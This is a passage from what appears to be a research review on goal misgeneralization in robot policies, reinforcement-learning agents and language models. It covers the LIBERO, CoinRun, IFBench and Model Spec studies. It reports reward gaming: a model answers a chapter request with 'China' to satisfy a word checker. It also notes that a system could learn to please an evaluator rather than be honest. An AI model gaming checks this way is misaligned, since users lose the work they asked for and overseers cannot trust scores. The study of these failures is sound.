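Poor motor skill alone doesn't explain the robots' failures. In most trials, π0.5 completed the old task, which requires finding a particular object, grasping it and putting it in a particular place. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scenes in one LIBERO-CF suite and repeated the same instructions, average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A less crowded scene is also physically easier, but the gripper's movements suggest that this is not the main reason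 for the improvement. Over 50 trials with counterfactual instructions, π0.5 closed its gripper sometimes around the requested object and sometimes around the old one. With no instruction, it mostly went to the old one.

Goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, requires that the model was capable of the intended task. A test by Fang and colleagues on a real robot arm comes close to meeting this condition. They fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene, then tested it on four other tasks, such as taking the left or right cup from a row of three identical ones. It completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, and 22 with two demonstrations of each. Two demonstrations are too few to teach the model to grasp a cup, but they may have taught it a new path as well as what the instruction meant.

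Some of the failures still came from a lack of skill. π0.5 touched the requested object more than twice as often as it finished the requested task, and in at least a quarter of the simulated trials it finished neither that task nor the usual one.

### Why the scene can decide the action

Fang and colleagues explain the results with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

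P(action | scene) is how likely the robot is to take an action given the scene alone. The other factor is how well the instruction fits that action.

As an invented example, suppose that in one kitchen scene a robot reaches for the bowl 99% of the time and the plate 1% of the time. An instruction then names the plate, which multiplies the odds of reaching for the plate by 20. Those odds are now 20 × 1/99, or about 0.2, so the robot still reaches for the bowl about five times in six. If the scene had favoured neither object, the same instruction would have sent the robot to the plate 95% of the time. A model can therefore respond to an instruction and still do the old task, because the instruction has too little influence to overcome the habit.

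Lian and colleagues explain why training gives the instruction so little influence. People who collect robot data usually repeat one task many times in a fixed scene, so anyone who sees the scene can guess the instruction. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the scene is written H(instruction | scene) and measured in bits. It limits how much the instruction can reveal about the right action beyond what the scene already shows:

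I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The LIBERO-Goal scene has ten equally common instructions, so H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In a scene with only one task, H is zero, and using the instruction doesn't help a model in training.

Lian and colleagues say that this prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction at all. That seems too strong, because the same network also trains on other scenes and has knowledge of language from its first stage of training. The inequality shows that training on a scene with one task does not reward using the instruction, but the model may have learned to use it elsewhere.

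### Scenes that reveal the task and scenes that do not

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compared these two kinds of scene in 21,350 simulated episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. They kept the starting scene fixed, replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there, and checked which task the robot completed.

In the LIBERO-Goal scene, where only the instruction identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of these episodes. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, where the surrounding objects identify the task, it did so in only 0–1% and almost always did the scene's usual task instead. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference in those scenes. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene also followed 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and none in LIBERO-Object. This policy could turn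 words into actions, so if it had learned a general rule to follow instructions, it should have applied that rule in both kinds of scene.

One weakness of this comparison is that the robot had practised all ten LIBERO-Goal instructions in that scene, so they were not counterfactual, whereas the swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object were new to their scenes. LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of LIBERO, helps to separate the two explanations. One of its tests keeps the scene but names a different object, creating a task that was not in training. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 scored 0% on this test in the LIBERO-Goal scene. Yet in Xie and Alanwar's study, π0.5 completed 97% of swapped instructions in that scene and 96% of paraphrased ones. There, the model seems largely to be telling ten known requests apart, even when they are reworded, rather than combining an action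 with a new object.

The recombination reading would predict more than this if the model could swap "bowl" for "plate". *Conditioning channels that don't condition* (2026), a set of research notes, summarises a similar result from an experiment with held-out combinations. Each object and each region of the table appeared in training, but certain objects never appeared in certain regions. Success fell from 44% to zero on those pairings, although the distances were no harder to reach. In the same set of experiments, ten times as many demonstrations, with objects placed all over the table, raised π0.5's success only from 4% to 6%.

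Xie and Alanwar ran a further 5,400 episodes with π0.5 across the suites. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, its results were less extreme than those for OpenVLA-OFT. It completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The results therefore depend on how a developer trains a model as well as on what the scene reveals.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to produce the fault on purpose. They fine-tuned a model on the LIBERO-Goal tasks after adding a coloured square to the corner of every image, with a different colour for each task. The image then identified the task, so H(instruction | scene) was zero and the model could have ignored the words. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the model followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. They think the model had already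 learned to map words to actions, so it did not need to learn what the colours meant. The experiment counts against the claim that an instruction loses its influence whenever it is redundant. It may lose influence only if the scene is also easier for the model to use. In that case, the contrast between LIBERO's suites is only a correlation across a few sets of tasks.

LIBERO may also exaggerate the problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's instructions are short and formulaic and its scenes constrained, so its results probably understate how much models respond to language in more varied settings.

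### Changing the instruction halfway

Even in the LIBERO-Goal scene, the view begins to reveal the task once the arm has started moving. In training, when the gripper was just above the bowl, the next step was nearly always to grasp it. *DERAIL* (2026) tests what happens when the user changes the instruction at that point. π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34.4% of the time when it came at step 25. A late change can also leave the arm in an awkward position, which may explain part of the drop.

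Another result in *DERAIL* is harder to attribute to awkward positions. A policy fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often failed to stop when it was given that instruction in the middle of a task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to grasp it anyway. Standing still takes no skill, so this is good evidence that the instruction was not controlling what the policy did.

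### When the words override what the robot sees

In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues described an almost opposite fault in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They tested six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks, swapping the positions of the requested object and another one without changing the instruction. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, although something else was there now. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. An agent in the video game CoinRun made a similar mistake when it ran to where the coin had always been.

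That test cannot show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, so Zhang and colleagues left the objects where they were and asked for a different one. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location of the scene's original task, as Fang and colleagues would expect. π0, π0.5 and a third model of the same family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The instruction did change where these models went, but it sent them to a location learned in training instead of to the object in view. This may also be why π0.5 finished neither task in 42% of Xie and Alanwar's swapped episodes, since it would often have grasped whatever stood in the learned location.

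The hospital robot made the same kind of mistake if it had learned "nurse" as "whoever is at the desk". But π0.5 also seems to represent the object's actual location. Attention is how one part of a transformer draws information from another. In π0.5, unlike in π0, the attention from an object's name to the image follows the object when it moves.

To find out whether this information affects the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. One goes through the image, where the network can match a name to an object, and the other goes directly from the words to the movements.

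| Condition | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The count of 29 is lower than 42 because it excludes reaches that a remembered location could explain. So the route through the image was already guiding some of the reaches, while the direct route sent the arm back to the old location. In the unchanged scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

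Of all the robot results, this one comes closest to showing that a single network can interpret an instruction without pursuing its goal. The model had located the object named in the instruction, but something else usually determined where the arm went. Even with the direct route blocked, the arm did not reach for the moved object in 136 episodes, so the failures must have other causes too.

These results also limit how far the behaviour in LIBERO-CF counts as "competent pursuit". A robot trying to get the old object should follow it when it moves. Most of the six models instead returned to a fixed place, which looks more like a practised routine with a narrow aim. Under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, the robot still performs the old task well in the scenes Fang and colleagues tested, but the same behaviour would fail if the room changed much.

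### How much the remedies help

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, requires no change to the original model. At each step it compares the movement the model would make with the instruction and the movement it would make from the images alone, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = images only + ω × (with instruction − images only)

Suppose the images alone would send the arm 10 cm towards the old object and adding the instruction reduces this to 8 cm. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves 10 + 1.5 × (8 − 10) = 7 cm. A larger ω corrects more strongly but makes the movements less accurate. For π0.5, success on counterfactual tasks rose from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model predicted the movement from images alone. With the separate model, completion of the old task fell by much more than success rose, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the method is better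 at stopping the old behaviour than at producing the requested one.

One alternative is to leave out the instruction at random during training, so that a single model learns to act both with and without it. On one suite, this reduced success on counterfactual tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, presumably because the model got more practice at acting without instructions. Adding demonstrations of the unusual tasks worked much better. In the test on a real robot arm, two demonstrations of each task raised success to 22 of 40, and adding guidance raised that to 30. But collecting demonstrations for every possible request in every scene would be impractical.

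Lian and colleagues instead change training to reward internal action signals that reveal more about the instruction than the scene alone does. Their method, LangForce, raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated test in unfamiliar surroundings. Xu and colleagues' method, APT, first uses images alone to train the part of the network that produces movements, and adds instructions only after that part has learned to move well. They compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO, which changes both the objects' positions and which objects are requested. The table gives averages over its four suites.

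| Model | Object moved, same instruction | Different object named, same scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 20% | 18% |
| APT, also fine-tuning the vision-language model | 27% | 28% |

LangForce made the robot more responsive to new words but worse at handling a new layout. Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot relies so heavily on the words that it neglects the camera image. A developer who fixes the fault Fang and colleagues found may therefore worsen the one Zhang and colleagues found. The best version of APT improves on both but still fails in nearly three quarters of trials.

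Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one. Without further training, π0.5 reached 52.6% of moved objects, up from 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of the tasks, up from 16.6%. When the instruction changes, *DERAIL* steers the arm away from the movements that competing tasks would call for. In one test, where the change came between steps 15 and 21, success rose from 5.8% to 54.6%. For slightly later changes, it reached only 14.2%.

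### Instructions against a pattern of earlier answers

Language models face a similar conflict when an instruction calls for one response and the conversation so far shows another. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 models on such conversations. The user first gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The user then asks factual questions, and the assistant answers each with "EU" in replies the researchers wrote in advance. After 1 to 50 of these contrary replies, the user asks one more question and the model answers for itself.

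Some instructions called for a fixed phrase like this, and others for a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. The table shows how often selected models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
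| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

Nearly all the models still followed fixed-phrase instructions at high rates after one contrary reply, but only six of the 13 did so more than half the time after three. Failure to understand the instructions cannot explain the drop, since few instructions are simpler than "always answer USA".

Models followed instructions more reliably when asked for full responses than for fixed phrases, and Camassa and Shiller tested why on three of the models. When the task was to label each question "science" or "humanities", the models had to read the question but gave one-word answers, and they were about as likely to stray from the instruction as with fixed phrases. When they had to write varied facts on an unrelated topic, they did at least as well as on the other full responses. Varying the answers seems to matter more than having to engage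 with the question, perhaps because a repeated word is easy to copy.

Camassa and Shiller found no significant correlation between how well models avoided copying a fixed phrase and their general capability, as measured by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and IFBench. For full responses, the correlation was 0.35 with GPQA and 0.55 with IFBench. Neither was statistically significant, though the IFBench result came close (p = 0.052). The sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a moderate effect and includes none newer than May 2026.

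Reasoning before answering helped a great deal in the two models they tested with and without it.

| Model | Fixed phrase, without reasoning | With reasoning | Full response, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

(Camassa and Shiller give GPT-5.2's score without reasoning as 17% in this comparison and 10% in the main one.) In some trials, Hermes-4 reasoned its way to the correct answer but then gave the wrong one. This is a minor parallel, in text, to π0.5 locating an object and reaching elsewhere.

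The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to say a fixed phrase that was true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", when the earlier replies said the opposite. When the two phrases were swapped, it followed 6%. The model's trained preferences seem to have made the difference, as the habitual task did for the robots.

Following the pattern is less clearly a mistake here than in the robot tests. The user keeps asking questions and never objects to the wrong answers, so a model might reasonably infer that the instruction no longer applies. It would then be acting on a different interpretation of what the user wants. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies this possibility more directly by testing how a single later sentence changes how a model interprets an instruction.

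We learn little from asking the models what they would do. Camassa and Shiller had them predict, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but the models followed the pattern so often that always predicting "the pattern" would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 93.1% of these trials but predicted that it would in only 13.8%. That was close to the average prediction for all 13 models, so its predictions didn't show that it followed the instruction more often than any other model.

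The pattern in these conversations comes from the prompt, whereas a robot's habit comes from training. Other tests of language models are closer to the robot case. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models a familiar task with an unusual instruction, such as returning twice the answer to a problem, and finds that they often give the ordinary correct answer instead. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…"*, a post from a US research institute, describes a test in which programs swap the meanings of familiar symbols such as "+" and "−". Of 11 models that received the new rules in writing, only Gemini 2.5 Pro applied them reliably, and it also failed on programs with more complex structures, such as nested loops.

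## Agents and reward models that learned a correlated goal

The LIBERO robots learned by copying demonstrations, and in a scene with only one task, they did not need to use their instructions. Learning from rewards can have a similar problem. If something else always accompanied the rewarded outcome in training, the agent cannot learn from the reward which of the two to pursue.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that had learned a correlated goal. In their version of the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot rely on a memorised route. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it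 to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

Some agents reach the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin weakly influenced where they went. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment over ten training runs and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

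Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A similar problem was harder to fix in a maze where the reward was cheese that always lay in the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner even after training with the cheese placed anywhere in a small area around it, and they improved only when that area was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the area is small.

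"Run to the end" may also be too neat a description of what the CoinRun agent learned, because two parts of its network learned different things. The critic, which estimated future reward, had come to value the end wall. It gave its highest estimates beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

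### A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem

In CoinRun, the agent confused an object with a place. In another maze experiment, the ambiguity was between an object's color and its shape. The reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, and no other object had just its color or just its shape. "Go to yellow things", "go to lines" and "go to yellow lines" would therefore all have earned full reward.

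The researchers then put a yellow gem and a red line in the maze. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it. Training on a combination of two features had not taught the agent that both were necessary, and the reward did not favor either feature.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the apparent explanation, that the agent learned the colour, is not quite right. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems only a fifth of the time, which could have favoured the gem. They redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents, most of which still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

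The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so the agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. On a black background, this determines what it sees in the tests:

| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on the green grid | Agent that relies on the red grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
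| Green line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, which looks like a preference for shape. Their training differed from the other agents' only in the random seed, which sets a network's initial connections and the levels it practises on. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

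The designers' description had two parts, "yellow" and "line", but many agents had apparently learned something that was neither, such as "bright in the green grid". Checking a few training runs can also miss some of these results. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### How training can divide the credit

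Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in a similar maze, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents on one or two target objects in turn, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Their networks and images differed from the earlier experiments', so neither result is a general law about colour and shape.

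The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although nothing in training required the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

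They also modelled how the scores arise. An object's score is the sum of the values the agent has learned for its colour and its shape. Training on a red cross raises the sum until the agent reliably goes to it, and then has little further effect. Suppose this happens at a score of 5:

value of red + value of cross = 5

Training fixes the combined value of "red" and "cross", but not how that value is divided between them. In a simplified version of the model, each feature's share is proportional to the square of how noticeable it is. If shape is twice as noticeable as colour and the total is 5, "cross" gets 4 and "red" gets 1. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red diamond, this agent takes the blue cross about 95% of the time.

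Suppose a developer retrains the agent on red diamonds. A red diamond already scores 1, so training adds only 4 points, of which "diamond" gets 3.2 and "red" gets 0.8. "Cross" keeps its 4 points. Between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent would still choose the cross 69% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only diamonds. Brown and Young found that values from the first stage persisted in their real agents too, and that a familiar feature held back the learning of a new one. But these effects seem modest overall, since a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

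### A misleading partner and a needless question

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports goal misgeneralization in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and following this partner worked well. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its rewards, so it had the evidence to notice the mistake. According to the paper, nobody had designed the agent to fail this way.

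Their language-model example used Gopher, a model with 280 billion adjustable connections. The prompt contained ten dialogues about expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each dialogue included questions to the user about the values of exactly two unknowns, followed by the model's answer. Gopher performed well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

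By the definition that Shah and colleagues use, Gopher's behaviour in the examples was consistent with both "ask only what you need, then calculate" and "ask at least one question, then calculate". When there were no unknowns, its behaviour was consistent with only the second goal. Gopher could plainly do the sum, so poor arithmetic did not cause the failure. Success like Gopher's with one and three unknowns usually counts as evidence that a model understands a task, but it was equally compatible with the wrong goal.

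In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that had needed keys to open chests went on collecting keys when it already had more than enough. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a milder effect of the same kind in a language model that had to reach a goal in a grid. The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to unlock a door. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and when two paths were available, it collected a useless key in 67.3% of runs. The paper suggests that the model's associations between keys and progress in games compete with the goal in the prompt.

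### Whether the designers specified the goal

The agent in the yellow-line maze made no mistake, because its training never showed whether a yellow gem or a red line was the better substitute. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers had wanted something yellow, the same behaviour would have been a success.

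The objection is weaker for CoinRun. Its reward rule rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever it lies, not for reaching the end, so the designers had specified the goal for the new levels too. The agent had no training experience that distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. The objection is weakest for the agent with the misleading partner, because it received penalties while it was making the mistake.

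With language models, even the developers may not know what their training rewarded. InstructGPT, which was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It seems to have learned to be informative whatever the consequences, but the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such advice to a refusal. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings of harmful answers were probably inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible example.

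*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, an agent may learn the wrong one even when the feedback is accurate. For example, if developers reward a system for answers that an evaluator accepts, the system could learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of learning to be honest, even if every verdict in training was correct. The proof does not show how often this happens.

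### Whether "follow the instruction" is itself a learned goal

The same ambiguity affects training on instructions. Good responses follow the instruction, but they also tend to be fluent, accurate, polite and similar to other text on the internet. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, asked which of these properties a reward model learns to favour. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to predict which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested it on 69 shifts from one kind of instruction to another.

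Many of the results were strong. After training on Python programming problems, the model picked the better response to 84% of questions about US history, compared with 50% for guessing. That was 87% of the accuracy it could reach by training on history questions. Training on ordinary Python also carried over to an altered version of the language, where the model reached 96% of the accuracy it could get by training on that version.

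Clymer and colleagues then wrote instructions that separated obedience from properties that usually go with it. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks and forbade an answer in capitals, but mentioned that answering in capitals would earn $100. The reward model often favoured disobedient responses to instructions like this, and it preferred accurate answers even when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Fine-tuning directly on such examples usually brought the reward model's accuracy close to 100%, so the failures did not come from a simple inability to tell the responses apart. But this training can teach a model new cues, so it is imperfect evidence of what the model could do before.

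Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned features that strongly correlated with following instructions. One clue came from comparing it with a simple rule that chooses the response that the original language model rates as more probable. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. It had probably not learned this exact rule, because the overlap between its mistakes and the rule's depended only weakly on how well the rule had worked in training. The researchers suggest that training may more easily pick up features that are common in internet text, such as an agreeable, human-like persona, but they have only weak evidence for this.

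This is an old result about models far weaker than today's. Larger models in the study did better on the ordinary shifts but no better, on average, on the probing ones. The sizes ranged only from 3 billion to 30 billion connections, which is too narrow to predict how current models would do. The study also tested only how models judge responses, and a model that writes responses could behave differently.

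### Training on constraints that a program can check

More recent work trains models to satisfy exact constraints, such as a word limit, using rewards from a program that checks their output. For years, the standard test was IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that even models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. It introduces IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

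Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's specific constraints. But the new constraints are also harder (one requires two statements for every question), so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole gap. The best models have since narrowed it. A comparison within IFEval is better evidence of narrow learning. Models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and with similarly shifted numbers in other constraints, did consistently worse than models trained with the numbers used in the test.

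Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models on IFEval's constraints and 29 others that do not appear in IFBench. The table shows the scores of one model, Tülu 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for satisfying constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and overall quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

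The model became much better at constraints it had not been trained on, but its ordinary answers got worse. In one extreme case, the model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer had to include certain words and meet a minimum length. Instead of answering, it repeated the required words over and over. Adding a reward for overall quality reversed most of the decline, but also most of the gain on IFBench.

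*LIFT*, published by AI21 Labs in October 2026, examines this problem. In its document-writing tasks, a program checks some constraints on each section, such as its language or how often a word appears, and a language model judges others, such as whether the section discusses a required subject. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B either on these tasks, called LIFT-Train, or on IFTrain, the 29 checkable constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench test models on broader instructions that neither training set imitates.

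| Test (scores out of 100) | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The changes on the last two tests are too small to prove much, but the responses are stronger evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median response to a set of held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. When one of these prompts asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution that used no word more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks.

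This is a fault in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization, because the checking program gave a full score to an answer that ignored the request. With LIFT-Train, which also rewards content, none of the high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words. A variant with prompts more like those in IFTrain also avoided the collapse, although the topics still differed.

Rewarding content replaces a poor proxy with a better one. The judging model still accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators had rejected, so a model could still learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying a reader. The collapse in length is also weak evidence of how the strongest current models behave, because the frontier models compared by type of constraint on LIFT's own test all scored close to the maximum on the content requirements.

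### What variety in training can fix

Variety in training helps a learner find the right goal only if it separates that goal from others correlated with it. CoinRun's levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Hill and colleagues' agent, by contrast, learned to use both colour and shape in rooms where the other object could match the target in either. Similar training for the yellow-line agent would have used mazes that also contained yellow gems and red lines, with no reward for reaching them.

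Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculated when such examples are too rare to guarantee the right goal. Suppose that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

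average loss ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

If training can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best possible score, it can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy whenever α, the share of levels that separate the proxy from the right goal, is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of levels separate them and the tolerance is 2%, the proxy policy scores high enough for training to stop there. Training may still find the right goal, and in CoinRun, separating the two in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement.

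Their remedy uses a second program to choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that pursues a proxy does worst where the proxy and the goal diverge, so those levels become common in its training. In their experiments, this made agents more robust but did not always prevent the failure. The method also requires a simulator that can produce levels where the proxy and the goal diverge, and a reward that is correct in those levels. IFTrain's reward is not correct in such cases, so extra practice on prompts where "China" earns full reward would only strengthen the habit.

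Designers also have to know what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training, and the assistant might keep booking restaurants after she asked for video calls. Training on written principles is another way to narrow down the intended goal.

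Variety in the training instructions helps a model interpret new ones. In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small transformers to apply rules such as "replace 'iss' with 'art'", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". With a million training examples in total, models trained on fewer than 300 different rules failed on new rules, while those trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. Variety within a narrow family, such as rules about repeated letters, often did not help models apply less restricted rules. But applying the rule was the only way to do well on this task, so the experiment does not show what a model learns when a different goal earns the same reward.

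The same limit applies to tests on new combinations of constraints. IFEval's 25 constraint types can form 2,300 sets of three. Suppose a model trains on half of the compatible sets and then satisfies every constraint in the other half. It has learned to handle new combinations, and may have learned general rules for them. But it would be equally likely to succeed whether it was trying to complete the user's task within the constraints or only to satisfy the checking program, so its success isn't evidence for one goal over the other.

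A single prompt like the one about the Chinese revolution is more informative, because the checker accepts a one-word answer when the reader wants a chapter. A model that answers "China" is probably not pursuing the user's task. A model that writes the chapter might be pursuing it, or might still be writing chapters because of its earlier training.

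## Language models trained on written principles

Some developers write down how a language model should behave, often with their reasons, and then train the model to match. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that guides training and evaluation.

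Developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant follows the document. These conversations cover only a tiny share of the situations the model will encounter, and developers hope the model will apply the principles in the rest. Suppose the document forbids deceiving people to reach a goal, and every example shows an assistant answering honestly in a chat. The model may later work alone in a company's email system, where deception would help it finish a task. It then has to combine a familiar principle with a role, tools and incentives that never appeared with that principle in training.

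*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), an economics paper, analyses an agent whose preferences shift in response to training in some situations and then guide its actions in all the others. If the preferences could shift in any way at all, the trainer could expect no benefit outside the trained situations. The hope that training will carry over to new situations therefore depends on something making some ways of extending the examples more likely than others, and a written document might do that.

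### Two values from the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether a document can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Their toy experiment had five steps:

1. They wrote two specifications that endorse the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains the preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American things.
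2. For each specification, they created a varied collection of artificial documents that discuss it.
3. They trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, one on each collection. This stage comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, so they call it midtraining.
4. They fine-tuned both models on exactly the same conversations, which express the cheese preferences and nothing else.
5. They asked both models about other subjects.

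The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues trained other models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese conversations. These models extended the values less well, so the cheese conversations helped the models apply the values more broadly, even though those conversations never mention art or politics.

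The cheese conversations leave the goal ambiguous, as CoinRun's levels did. In the maze with the yellow line, what the agent learned seems to have depended on which colours it could detect most easily, whereas here it depended on a written explanation. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a goal specified in words can extend beyond its examples.

A calculation with Bayes' rule, using invented numbers, shows why training might need both the documents and the examples. It treats the model as uncertain about which preferences its assistant character has. Before any of this training, the probabilities are 1% that the character values affordability, 1% that it values American things, 5% that it likes certain cheeses and nothing more, and 93% that it has no such preferences. The affordability documents raise the first probability to 20%. The cheese conversations have a probability of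 100% under each of the first three hypotheses and 5% under the last.

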